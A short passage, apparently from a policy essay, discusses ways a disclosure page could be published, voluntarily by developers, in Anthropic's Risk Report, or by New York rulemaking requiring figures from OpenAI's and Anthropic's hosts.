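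A developer could publish this page voluntarily, and Anthropic could put it in its next Risk Report. New York's new office could also try to use its rulemaking power to require it. Such a rule would apply to developers, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to get the figures from their hosts and might need to change their contracts.
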